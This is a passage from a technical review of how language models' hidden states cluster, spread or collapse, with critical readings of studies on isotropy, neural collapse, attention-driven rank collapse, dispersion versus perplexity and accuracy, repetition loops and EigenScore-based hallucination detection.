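5. Generate 1,000 null sets in this way and compute the p-value from their scores as in a permutation test.

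With two groups, the right-angled groups score 1, well above the average of a little under 0.8 for their null sets. The fan's score of 0.76 is unremarkable, because its null sets average about 0.77.

When there are fewer vectors than coordinates, this test is conservative and can miss loose clusters. Projecting the vectors onto their first 10 or 20 principal directions before step 2 helps if the clusters lie in those directions. A small p-value can also come from other departures from normality, such as a few extreme outliers or a strongly curved cloud, so it is worth checking for a gap between the clusters.

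One check is to project the vectors onto the line between two cluster centres and look for a gap in the middle. The clusters should be found in half of the texts and the vectors from the other half projected. With 100 vectors of 768 coordinates, some plane will split them perfectly into almost any two groups, so the vectors used to find the clusters can seem to have a gap even if the grouping is arbitrary.

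### Clusters in real models

#### Separate clusters or a long cloud

In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) accepted that the vectors of models such as BERT and ERNIE lie in a narrow cone. But they found isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces within it, and argued that the space is isotropic when viewed locally. On this account, the high average cosine is a poor guide to how much room the models have to distinguish words.

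Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy*, tested this by grouping the vectors with k-means clustering and subtracting each group's mean. BERT and RoBERTa vectors became almost isotropic within the groups, but GPT-2 vectors remained far from isotropic, which contradicts Cai and colleagues. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that the disagreement comes from using cosine similarity to measure isotropy. This is plausible because centering a group on its mean pushes its average cosine similarity close to zero, whatever the group's shape.

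Neither result shows whether there are gaps between the groups. K-means would also cut a single long cloud into pieces rounder than the whole. For example, it would cut a strip ten times as long as it is wide into ten squares. We would therefore expect higher isotropy inside k-means groups whether the data has real clusters or is a single elongated cloud.

#### Does isotropy exclude clusters?

Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that a set of vectors can't be both isotropic and clustered. A good silhouette score requires small distances within groups and large ones between them. They restate isotropy, as measured by IsoScore, as the goal of making all pairwise distances large, which conflicts with keeping the distance small for every pair within a group. They conclude that training for classification should produce clusters and reduce isotropy, because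 a linear classifier works best when all the vectors with the same label coincide.

To test this, they optimised sentence and word vectors directly for four classification tasks. Over 1,000 updates, silhouette scores rose and IsoScore fell in every task, with correlations between the two measures ranging from −0.81 to −0.98. Experiments on eight further datasets gave similar results. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions during training will correlate strongly.

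The mathematical claim is too strong. Four tight groups at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have the same variance in both directions, so their IsoScore is 1, and their silhouette score is also 1. The argument fails because it drops the denominator of a cosine, a limitation Mickus and Attieh acknowledge. Without the denominator, their isotropy objective grows when all the vectors get longer, but IsoScore doesn't change.

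A weaker version of the claim is correct. The centres of K tight groups span at most K − 1 directions after centering, so a set with fewer than 769 tight groups can't be isotropic in 768 dimensions. With two labels, as in their task of telling positive from negative sentences, completely clustered hidden states vary along only one direction. But anisotropy doesn't imply clusters, since a single elongated cloud is also anisotropic. IsoScore isn't affected by the shared direction, so even the weaker version is irrelevant to a high mean cosine.

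#### Collapse by next token

The final layer is a natural place to look for clusters because its hidden states are used only to predict the next token. Image classifiers trained for long enough show a pattern called neural collapse, in which the final-layer vectors of each class move close to their average and the class averages spread out evenly. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) looked for the same pattern in language models by treating each possible next token as a class.

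They trained small models of 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple generated children's stories with 29,233 distinct tokens. For each token, they grouped the final hidden states at all positions where that token came next. Then they divided the variance within groups by the squared distance between group averages, giving extra weight to groups that were close together.

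This ratio fell sharply during training and as models grew, more with width than with depth. It didn't reach zero, and it can't in ordinary text, because the same hidden state can belong to more than one group. For example, over half of the TinyStories sequences begin "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of these continue with a comma, but the hidden state after "time" is the same whether or not a comma follows.

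The group averages didn't become evenly spaced in angle either. A d-dimensional space has room for at most d + 1 vectors at equal, maximal angles, which in these models is far fewer than the 29,233 group averages. The mean cosine between the centered group averages fell to about 0.001, but centering alone would bring it close to zero. These cosines varied more in larger models. Wu and Papyan suggest that the similarity became concentrated in certain pairs of tokens.

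Models with stronger collapse had lower validation loss, but model size could explain both. Wu and Papyan therefore trained 21 copies of one two-layer model that differed only in the order of the training data. The collapse ratio explained 19% of the variance in loss (p = 0.049), which is weak evidence because they tested seven measures. Two other measures each explained about 49% (p ≤ 0.0002): how uniformly the group averages were spread over a sphere, and how often choosing the nearest group average gave the same prediction as the output matrix. It is unknown whether these relationships hold in larger models.

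The mean pairwise cosine would barely change with this kind of clustering. Suppose 2% of random pairs of positions share a next token. If the cosine of those pairs rose from 0.5 to 1 and nothing else changed, the overall mean would rise by 0.01. The mean alone is also not enough to establish the clusters that Li and colleagues observed during training, which the next section covers.

### Why attention draws tokens together

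An attention head computes weighted averages, and averaging values makes them more alike. For example, two tokens might be represented by the numbers 0 and 10, with each giving 70% of its attention to itself and 30% to the other. If the averages replace the original numbers, the tokens become 3 and 7 after one layer, and 4.2 and 5.8 after two. Each layer shrinks the difference to 40% of its previous size.

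#### Rank collapse

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that pure attention converges much faster than this. Their network has only attention layers, with no feed-forward networks and no residual connections, the additions that carry each token's previous vector forward. Let r be the size of what remains after subtracting one best-fitting common vector from every token. Their bound after L layers has the form

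r_L ≤ C^((3^L − 1)/2) · r₀^(3^L)

where C depends on the size of the weights and the number of heads. Each layer therefore roughly cubes the remaining differences. If C is 1 and r starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two, and less than one hundred-millionth after three. The differences shrink ever faster because similar tokens also distribute their attention similarly, so their weighted averages become even more alike. The bound guarantees collapse only if the weights and the initial differences are small enough, but in experiments Dong and colleagues saw it far more widely.

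In the limit of rank collapse, all tokens have the same vector, so the mean pairwise cosine and the effective rank are both 1. Rank collapse is therefore an extreme case of a shared direction and doesn't produce separate groups.

Dong and colleagues also examined what prevents this in real transformers:

- Residual connections can stop the collapse completely, because they give each token's original vector a path around every attention layer. The proof shows that this is possible for some weights, not that it happens for all.
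- Feed-forward networks can slow the collapse, because they can stretch small differences between tokens.
- Layer normalisation doesn't prevent it.

Dong and colleagues ran excerpts from Wikipedia biographies through trained BERT, ALBERT and XLNet models. The tokens collapsed rapidly in all three when the residual connections were removed. Keeping the feed-forward networks didn't help, but they caution that these networks had been trained on very different inputs from the ones they received in this test. Feed-forward networks also don't always separate hidden states, and the one in the GPT-2 medium block described earlier made passages much more similar.

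#### Groups that last a long time

*A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) uses a different model to show that tokens can collapse even with residual connections. The model treats depth as continuous time and tokens as points on a unit sphere. Each token moves from its current position, as with a residual connection, towards a weighted average of all the tokens. The weight token i gives to token j is proportional to exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ), so a larger β makes attention sharper.

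In three or more dimensions, the tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement, for any value of β. They converge exponentially fast if they all start in the same hemisphere.

Sharp attention can delay this for a long time. If there are only two tokens, at an angle θ, and each gives the other a weight w, the angle shrinks at a rate of 2w sin θ. With β = 9, tokens 10 degrees apart give each other a weight of 0.47, and the angle shrinks at 0.16 radians per unit of time. At 90 degrees the weight is only 0.0001, and the angle shrinks about 650 times more slowly. If one layer corresponds to one unit of time, tokens that start 90 degrees apart would move less than two degrees closer over 100 layers.

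Nearby tokens therefore merge quickly into a few groups, which then merge slowly. Geshkovski and colleagues observed these two stages in simulations. In *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models*, Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024) proved that long-lived patterns arise when very many tokens start out almost evenly spread, and that β determines which pattern appears.

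This literature uses "clustering" for both stages, the temporary groups and the collapse of all tokens to one direction. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (2025) uses "clustering" and "synchronization" interchangeably for the collapse. In this report's terms, the collapse is a shared direction with no clusters, and only the temporary groups, which have gaps between them, are clusters.

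#### How far the theory applies

The theorems assume one attention head, no feed-forward layers, and no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other. They also set the query, key and value matrices to the identity. The choice of value matrix matters most, because the identity makes tokens attract one another. With minus the identity as the value matrix, the same equation would push them apart. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023) studied an earlier model with fixed weights and found that the value matrix determines what kind of shape the tokens converge to.

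The evidence from a trained model comes from ALBERT, which suits the theory unusually well because it reuses the same weights in every layer. Geshkovski and colleagues ran one randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraph through it and plotted the cosines between its tokens. The share of cosines near 1 grew through the 24th and last layer, and kept growing when they ran the model for 48 layers. One paragraph in one model is weak evidence, and a growing peak near 1 could come from several clusters or from one shared direction.

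Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. In *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, Rigollet (2025) reviews results for an unlimited number of tokens. If β is small and the average of the starting vectors isn't zero, the tokens approach a single direction exponentially fast. For large β, some arrangements instead stay in several clusters permanently. Rigollet also notes that causal attention leads to closely related behaviour, and that other common kinds of normalisation change the speed of clustering but don't prevent it. *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape* (Geshkovski, 2026) covers feed-forward layers, and *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) covers the effect of training.

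All of these results concern tokens in the same prompt. In the model with identity matrices, the final direction depends on the starting tokens, so tokens from two different prompts would generally end up pointing in different directions. This fits the contrast described earlier between similarity within and across prompts in Llama models. Tokens pooled from several prompts may therefore form one cluster per prompt, whatever the prompts are about.

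## Does dispersion track how well a model predicts and answers?

Li and colleagues argue that language models predict text better when their hidden states point in more varied directions. But much of their evidence compares different texts within one model. Dispersion could be higher on texts that are easier to predict without being higher in better models.

### Easy and hard texts

Their main experiment covered ten models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. They sampled 100,000 segments of 512 tokens from Wikipedia articles, news stories and scientific papers. They sorted the segments from lowest to highest perplexity and grouped them into bins of about 100. Then they measured the dispersion of the final-layer hidden states in each bin.

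Bins with lower perplexity had higher dispersion in every model family and for all three kinds of text. Three Llama models showed the same pattern when the Vendi score was used instead of dispersion. In Llama-3.2-1B, the early layers showed no clear correlation, but the correlation grew stronger in deeper layers. This correlation emerged mainly through pretraining.

The link between the final layer and the next token may explain these findings. When a model is unsure what comes next, it tends to spread its probability over the same common words, whatever the text. When it is confident, the hidden state has to favour one token, and different tokens require different directions. Dispersion would then measure how confident and how varied the predictions are. In support of this, Li and colleagues found the same correlation using only the perplexity of the last token, with contexts of 16 to 256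 tokens. But if this explanation is right, perplexity and dispersion would both be low when every text in a bin led confidently to the same token.

Binning makes the relationship look tighter than it is for single texts, because averaging over 100 segments removes most of the variation between them. Li and colleagues also spaced the bins evenly by perplexity, so rare, extreme texts count as much as ordinary ones. A bin of very high-perplexity segments might consist mostly of one kind of text, such as lists of names, which could lower its dispersion for a reason other than their perplexity.

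### Similar contexts during fine-tuning

Li and colleagues found that as a model's training loss fell, its hidden states spread out even among passages that lead into the same phrase, so the higher dispersion didn't come only from separating unrelated texts. They took 500 ten-token phrases that each occur at least 100 times in WikiText-103, and for each phrase they treated 100 of the passages leading up to it as a cluster. As they trained Llama-3.2-1B on WikiText-103, the cosine distance from hidden states to their cluster's centre rose, and so did the distance between the centres.

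The model was already pretrained, so this is a result about fine-tuning. The model made five passes over the corpus that supplied the phrases, and may have learned to tell the passages apart by memorising them. Despite an apparent conflict, this result and Wu and Papyan's finding that hidden states collapse into groups by next token can both hold, because Wu and Papyan measured the ratio of spread within groups to distance between groups, which can fall while both grow.

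Li and colleagues also compared two ways of fine-tuning the same model. Updating all its weights raised dispersion more than LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The fully fine-tuned model also predicted better, with a perplexity of 8.4 against 8.8 for the LoRA model. However, it was trained for five passes over the data and the LoRA model for one, so the amount of training could explain both differences.

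### Changing dispersion on purpose

Li and colleagues tested whether dispersion causes better prediction by training GPT-2 small from scratch on WikiText with an extra loss term. The "push-away" version rewards a high average cosine distance between the final-layer hidden states in a batch, and the "squeeze" version penalises it. The table gives test perplexity after 1,000 training steps.

| Learning rate | Ordinary training | Push-away | Squeeze |
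|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 111.3 | 108.2 | 137.0 |
| 0.0007 | 96.7 | 93.6 | 124.2 |
| 0.0005 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 101.7 |

At the best learning rate, the term that squeezes hidden states together raised perplexity by 23%, and the term that pushes them apart lowered it by 1%. The comparison favors the push-apart term, because Li and colleagues chose its weight from eleven values using a validation set but report the squeeze term only at a weight of 0.1. The best of eleven runs can beat a single run by luck, and Li and colleagues don't report how much results vary across repeated runs. Halving the learning rate lowered perplexity far more than the push-apart term did.

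The squeeze result is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that good prediction requires dispersion. In principle, a model could satisfy the squeeze term with little harm to its predictions by giving all its hidden states a large common component that raises every token's score equally. Training evidently didn't bring GPT-2 to this solution in 1,000 steps (about 33 million tokens). Perplexity in the squeeze runs was still falling fast at that point and had dropped by about 40% since step 500. Strong models with mean cosines near 0.99 in their middle layers suggest that, with longer training, a model can predict well despite high similarity. Training with a penalty on some irrelevant property of the hidden states would help show how much of the damage comes from adding any competing objective.

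The push-away term worked better when the training data mixed Wikipedia text with Python code and the term separated only pairs from different sources. At a learning rate of 0.0007, perplexity fell from 175.7 to 150.2 on Wikipedia and from 22.8 to 20.8 on code. This is evidence that separating two known groups helps, but not that spreading out hidden states in general does. Li and colleagues call dispersion a "functional driver" of performance when discussing the squeeze test, but they say in their limitations that causality remains unsettled. They also note that average cosine distance may miss other aspects of the geometry and that most of the texts were English.

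#### A larger test

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried a similar loss on more models in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*. The loss pushes apart the hidden states of the tokens in each sequence at every layer. They continued training four existing models on 200 million tokens of WikiText-103, with three random seeds each, and averaged the scores on ten benchmarks.

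| Model | Before | Ordinary loss | With dispersion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 34.35 | 34.95 | 35.61 |
| GPT-2 medium | 37.80 | 38.55 | 39.35 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.11 | 45.93 | 47.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.18 | 54.57 | 55.68 |

The gains over the ordinary loss range from 0.7 to 1.5 points and exceed the spread between seeds. The reported gain for GPT-2 small is probably too high, because Liu and colleagues tried seven settings of the loss on that model, scored them on the same ten benchmarks, and report the best. The other six settings average 35.34, which would make the gain about 0.4 points.

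They also compared the dispersion loss with active forgetting, which periodically resets the embedding table during training. With active forgetting, GPT-2 small scored 35.36, which wasn't significantly different from its result with the dispersion loss, and Qwen3-0.6B got more than half of the gain it got from the dispersion loss. The other two models did worse with active forgetting than with ordinary training. Some of the benefit in the smaller models may therefore come from disturbing the training rather than from dispersion itself.

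They then trained Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens, with and without the dispersion loss. The average score was 36.01 with the loss and 34.84 without it. The model trained with the loss scored higher on six benchmarks and lower on four. Its TruthfulQA score was 7.4 points higher, and excluding that benchmark would reduce the average gain to 0.5 points. Several scores were close to guessing, including about 25% on MMLU, which has four choices per question. Because this experiment compared only one pair of runs, it is weaker evidence than the continued training, despite its much larger scale.

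### Correct and incorrect answers

Li and colleagues also claim that dispersion rises with accuracy. They sorted benchmark questions by whether a model had answered them correctly, then drew sets of 100 questions, varying the share of correct answers from 0% to 100%. In all three Llama models they tested, sets with more correct answers generally had higher dispersion.

Most of this trend follows from how they built the sets. If a fraction p of the questions have correct answers, a random pair contains two correct answers with probability p², one of each with probability 2p(1 − p), and two incorrect answers with probability (1 − p)². The expected dispersion is therefore

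D(p) = p²A + 2p(1 − p)B + (1 − p)²C

where A is the mean cosine distance between two correctly answered questions, B between a correct and an incorrect one, and C between two incorrect ones. This ignores a small correction for sets of only 100.

For the 8B model on MMLU, the sets with all correct and all incorrect answers give A = 0.1395 and C = 0.0801. The 50% set then gives B = 0.1274. These three numbers predict the other eight rows:

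| Correct answers | Reported dispersion | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1374 | 0.1367 |
| 80% | 0.1342 | 0.1333 |
| 70% | 0.1310 | 0.1291 |
| 60% | 0.1244 | 0.1242 |
| 40% | 0.1127 | 0.1123 |
| 30% | 0.1048 | 0.1053 |
| 20% | 0.0979 | 0.0976 |
| 10% | 0.0894 | 0.0892 |

Every prediction is within one standard error of the reported value, so the eleven rows are not separate confirmations. Because the formula rises steadily with p whenever A > B > C, the whole trend reflects one finding, that the correctly answered questions are further apart than the incorrectly answered ones.

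Topic could explain why hidden states are more spread out for correct answers than for incorrect ones. If a model answers most history, law and biology questions correctly but fails at calculations, its correct answers cover more subjects than its mistakes. Confidence in the answer letter is another possible cause. When confidence is high, the hidden state should strongly favour one letter, while low-confidence states should lie closer together. Comparing correct and incorrect answers with the same mix of subjects and chosen letters would help to separate these explanations.

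The size of the effect varies between benchmarks. The next table shows how much higher dispersion is when all the answers are correct than when all are incorrect.

| Benchmark | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 37% | 65% | 74% |
| ARC-Challenge | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| HellaSwag | 16% | 39% | 46% |
| QuAIL | 3% | 24% | 36% |
| IFEval | 3% | 1% | 3% |

IFEval is the only one of the five benchmarks without multiple-choice questions, and its trend is weak in all three models. In the 3B model, the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. The weak trend fits the explanation based on answer letters, but QuAIL is multiple-choice and its trend can be weak too.

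#### Using it without labels

Li and colleagues suggest sorting unlabelled questions by dispersion to find the ones a model will get wrong. But dispersion can only be measured across a set of questions, and they needed the correct answers to build their sets, which unlabelled questions lack. One could score each question by its average distance from the others, but that would be a different test from the one they ran.

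They also report that perplexity hardly changed between the sets, and conclude that dispersion captures more than the model's confidence in the next token. In the 1B model, perplexity was slightly higher in the more dispersed sets, the reverse of the pattern in ordinary text. However, they measured the perplexity of the question, not the answer. The obvious alternative to dispersion is the probability the model gives its chosen answer, which needs no labels and is available for every question.

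In a further test, they used 20% of MMLU to learn how accuracy depends on dispersion, chose a method on another 10%, and predicted accuracy on the remaining 70%. The average error was 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points. A simpler way to estimate accuracy over the whole remainder is to assume that it equals the accuracy on the labelled 20%. With about 2,800 labelled questions, that estimate would typically be off by less than one point.

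### Answer letters and isotropy cliffs

Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) show in *Isotropy Cliffs* that answer letters can dominate the hidden states at the last position of a multiple-choice prompt. They tested five models on four benchmarks. In each model, hidden states for different correct answers were mostly mixed together at one layer and much better separated at the next. For Qwen3-8B on OpenBookQA, k-means clustering recovered the model's chosen letters with a score of 0.005 at layer 23 and 0.94 at layer 24, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

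IsoScore usually drops sharply at the same point, a drop that Coskun and colleagues call an isotropy cliff. Accuracy tended to be higher when the drop was steeper across benchmarks, prompt formats and numbers of worked examples, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 in the five models.

Less isotropy goes with better answers here, but this result and that of Li and colleagues can both hold because dispersion can rise while isotropy falls. If hidden states move away from a shared average towards four points, one for each letter, their dispersion rises, but their IsoScore falls because four points span only three dimensions after centering.

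Much of the correlation comes from differences between benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the hardest of the four, isotropy rose instead of falling in 57 of 60 combinations of model, prompt format and number of examples. MMLU-Pro also has more answer choices, which should spread the clusters over more directions and make guesses less likely to be correct. The relationship is less consistent within a single benchmark. Calculated from the published ARC-Easy results, the rank correlation between steepness and accuracy is about 0.63 in Llama-3.2-3B but −0.14 in Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy barely varied.

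Coskun and colleagues also tried to prevent the drop by removing the ten directions with the most variance. Doing this just after the drop lowered accuracy on OpenBookQA from 79% to 41% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 69% to 35% in Mistral-7B. Removing ten directions at the three preceding layers lowered it by at most 7 points. But the removal after the drop also destroyed the answer clusters, so accuracy may have fallen because the answers were deleted, regardless of any effect on isotropy. Qwen3-8B lost only 3 points, because its clusters formed again about five layers later than usual.

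### Do better models have higher dispersion?

To compare models, Li and colleagues use a "dispersion gap" computed from the rows of the output matrix, not from hidden states. For mathematics, it is the mean distance between the rows for digits plus the mean distance between digits and ordinary words. They report that it ranks Qwen models perfectly by their accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, with rank correlations above 0.95. Their published distances give the following gaps:

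| Model | Euclidean gap | Cosine gap | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.13 | 1.26 | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.59 | 1.41 | 49.8% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.64 | 1.43 | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.43 | 1.18 | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2.09 | 1.32 | 55.4% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.15 | 1.34 | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.15 | 1.22 | 55.6% |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 2.21 | 1.25 | 93.9% |

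Among models of the same size, both gaps rank the models in order of accuracy. Across all eight models, the rank correlation with accuracy is only about 0.43 for the Euclidean gap and 0.14 for the cosine gap. The increase in a gap also poorly predicts the increase in accuracy. At 1.5B, the distilled model's Euclidean gap is 2% larger than the Math model's, while its accuracy is 34 points higher.

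For code, the Euclidean and cosine gaps can rank two models of the same size differently. CodeLlama-7B solves 33.5% of the programming problems in HumanEval, and Llama2-7B solves 12.2%. CodeLlama-7B has a larger Euclidean gap (4.70 against 2.94) but a slightly smaller cosine gap (1.909 against 1.926), so its rows for code have mostly become longer rather than more varied in direction. At 13B, CodeLlama has the larger gap on both measures.

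Li and colleagues also measured the gap at 30 checkpoints of OLMo-7B's pretraining and found rank correlations of 0.90 with mathematics scores and 0.95 with code scores. Any quantity that grows steadily during training would correlate with improving scores. A stricter test would compare changes in the gap with changes in the scores from one checkpoint to the next.

Liu and colleagues compared hidden states directly, using tokens from the same text. Within a model family, similarity rose less consistently from layer to layer in larger models. They found the same trend across four small GPT-2-like models that differed only in the width of their feed-forward networks. Their main measure is the rank correlation between mean cosine similarity and layer number, so a steady rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts as much as one from 0.10 to 0.99. The trend is weaker when measured by average similarity in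 the last few layers.

Their results on distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, are evidence against a close link between dispersion and performance. Qwen2.5 models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had much the same pattern of similarity as the undistilled models. The distilled models appear to be the ones in the table above, which do far better at mathematics than the undistilled ones.

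### Middle layers

How well a layer works also depends on the task. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested each layer's hidden states on 32 tasks, such as classifying, grouping and ranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average improvements of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. This fits with the last layer being specialised for predicting the next token.

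In Pythia models, entropy across a prompt's tokens was also lowest in the middle layers, meaning that the tokens' hidden states were spread over the fewest directions there. This dip grew during training and was deeper in larger models. If entropy measures dispersion within a prompt, the best layers for these tasks are among the least dispersed, and larger models have less dispersion in their middle layers.

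A first token with a very long vector could create the same dip, because Skean and colleagues compute entropy from vectors at their original lengths. A hundred unrelated vectors of equal length have an effective rank of 100. Making one of them 100 times as long reduces the effective rank to about 1.1 but hardly changes the mean cosine. All seven measures that Skean and colleagues tested correlated with task scores across the layers of Pythia-410M. The correlations were strongest for curvature and for two measures of whether a text keeps a similar representation after small changes such as typing errors.

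### Pretraining and post-training

In OLMo-2 and Pythia models, dispersion did not track the loss closely during pretraining. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured dispersion as the effective rank of last-layer hidden states, using the last token of each text. They subtracted the average first, so their measure excludes the shared direction. Effective rank fell early in training, grew two- to threefold, and then shrank again, while the loss fell almost continuously.

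As effective rank rose during the expansion, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came during the later contraction. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases.

Removing the ten directions with the most variance from OLMo-2-7B lowered its SciQ accuracy only from 97.0% to 96.6%, while keeping only those ten lowered it to 15.5%. Removing ten directions hurt performance far more in Coskun and colleagues' experiment, probably because those directions came from multiple-choice prompts and encoded the answer letters.

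After pretraining, effective rank rose or fell depending on the training method. In an 8B Llama model, it rose when the model trained on example answers and then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It fell during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model solved more after reinforcement learning than before it when given 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when given 256. Li, Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model explore different solutions, though they describe their findings as primarily correlational.

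## Does similarity track the coherence of text?

Coherence can mean that a text's words are in a sensible order, that the text moves forward instead of looping, or that it agrees with other answers to the same question. To study order, researchers compare the hidden states of all the tokens in one text. To study looping, they compare hidden states from successive steps of one generation, and to study agreement, they compare one hidden state from each answer. Similarity tends to be high in disordered and looping text, but also among answers that agree.

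### Ordered and shuffled text

In *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) compared how Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B represent texts and shuffled copies of them. They used the first 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 texts from the Pile, a corpus drawn from 22 sources.

Shuffling a text meant dividing it into equal blocks and putting the blocks in random order. The mildest level used four blocks of 256 tokens, which leaves most sentences intact. Each further level used four times as many blocks, up to 1,024 blocks of one token, which destroys the grammar. A shuffled copy contains the same tokens as the original, so neither vocabulary nor length can explain a difference between them.

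Viswanathan and colleagues found that in Llama, the mean cosine similarity between a text's tokens was higher in shuffled copies than in the original. They tested all the levels of shuffling on only one text, and similarity rose with the amount of shuffling. For the full set of texts, they compared the originals only with fully shuffled copies. They say the general pattern holds in other models too, but they plot cosine similarity only for Llama.

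In these results, high similarity within a text therefore indicates disorder rather than coherence. This may be because an uncertain model makes similar predictions at every position, as suggested earlier for the low dispersion of Li and colleagues' harder texts. But this explains the high similarity in the last layers better than in the early ones.

#### Intrinsic dimension and loss

The estimated intrinsic dimension of a text's tokens peaked in the early to middle layers, and shuffling made this peak higher. Shuffled tokens can point in more similar directions and still have a higher estimated dimension, because the estimate depends only on how evenly spaced close neighbours are. For the same reason, the estimate is infinite for the cone described earlier, even though the cone's vectors share a direction.

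Shuffled text seems to be a mild case of this. At layer 10 of Llama, close to the peak, a token and its two nearest neighbours formed a triangle closer to equilateral in shuffled texts than in ordinary ones. Around the peak, tokens in shuffled texts also kept fewer of their nearest neighbours from one layer to the next.

Viswanathan and colleagues then correlated the logarithm of intrinsic dimension with the average next-token loss across the 2,244 unshuffled texts. The correlation was positive in all three models and strongest near the peak, so texts that were harder to predict tended to have a higher estimated dimension. This doesn't show that cosine similarity tracks loss. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* argues that these estimates don't follow the true dimension, so it is safer to read the result as a link between loss and the spacing of neighbouring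 tokens.

The choice of vectors can reverse the effect of shuffling. According to Viswanathan and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used only the last token of each text and found that shuffling lowered the estimated dimension. Both results can hold, because the tokens within one shuffled text may be evenly spaced while the last tokens of many shuffled texts lead to much the same vague prediction.

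Shuffling is also a crude form of incoherence. A grammatical text that contradicts itself or abruptly changes subject might have no higher similarity than a coherent one. And raw similarity is a poor way to compare different texts, because a text that repeats the same few words will have high similarity even if it is well ordered. The difference in similarity between a text and its shuffled copy is a better measure of order.

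### Loops in generated text

When a model repeats a phrase, each token in it recurs with the same recent context and the same next token, so that token's hidden states should become nearly identical across repetitions. Different tokens in the phrase needn't become more alike, so the effect on mean pairwise similarity depends on the length of the phrase.

Suppose 200 generated tokens consist entirely of one repeated phrase. Hidden states at the same point in the phrase have a cosine of 1, and all other pairs have a cosine of 0.3, the same as in ordinary text from this model. The mean is then:

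| Length of the phrase | Pairs at the same point | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 49.7% | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens | 9.5% | 0.37 |
| 50 tokens | 1.5% | 0.31 |

Mean pairwise cosine similarity would detect the two-token loop but almost certainly miss the 50-token one. A more sensitive test compares each hidden state with the one a fixed number of tokens earlier, and repeats this for different gaps. In a 50-token loop, the average cosine similarity at a gap of 50 would be 1.

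Studies of repetition confirm that hidden states change when a model starts to loop, though not all of them measure cosine similarity. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) tracks a model's internal states through a text on a map with regions typical of repetition and of ordinary generation. During repeated passages, the states moved into the repetition region and stayed there. In several examples, they began to move during the first occurrence of the phrase that was later repeated.

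This could provide an early warning, but the examples are all texts that went on to loop. Judging how useful the warning is would require counting how often ordinary text enters the same region and leaves it again. Also, the region is defined by examples of repetition, so finding repeated passages there doesn't show that their hidden states have a high cosine similarity.

*Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compared repetition that follows natural text with repetition that a model picks up from patterns in its prompt. It examined the probabilities of the chosen tokens, the activity of attention heads and the effect of attempts to stop the repetition, and concluded that several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Different kinds of loop may therefore have different signatures, and a threshold set on one kind may fail on another.

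#### Stuck or finished

*Hidden-State Signals in Iterative LLM Repair*, an informal 2026 post on the Hugging Face forum, describes a case where high similarity had two opposite meanings. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model repeatedly tried to fix a program with five related bugs. Every 50 tokens, the author recorded the hidden state at layer 27 and computed its highest cosine similarity with any earlier recorded state.

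In several runs, mean pairwise similarity rose before the output began to loop, and in two cases it revealed a lack of progress that text-based detectors missed. But it was also high when the model had settled on a correct solution. Two of eight runs succeeded when high similarity triggered an intervening prompt, compared with three of eight without these prompts. That difference is far too small to show that the prompts did harm, and the experiment used only one model and one task.

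The measure can also rise during a long run even if the model is no more stuck than before, because the highest of many cosines tends to be larger than the highest of a few. Comparing each hidden state with a fixed number of earlier ones would avoid this.

### Agreement among answers

If a model knows the answer to a question, several sampled answers should say much the same thing. If it is guessing, they should vary. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, used this idea to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. Their measure, EigenScore, works as follows:

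1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Take the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer.
3. Subtract from each hidden state the average of its own coordinates.
4. Compute the dot product of every pair of hidden states, including each one with itself, and arrange the results in a ten-by-ten table.
5. Add 0.001 to each entry on the diagonal, so that no eigenvalue is zero.
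6. Take the eigenvalues λ of the table and average their logarithms:

EigenScore = (1/10) · Σ ln λ

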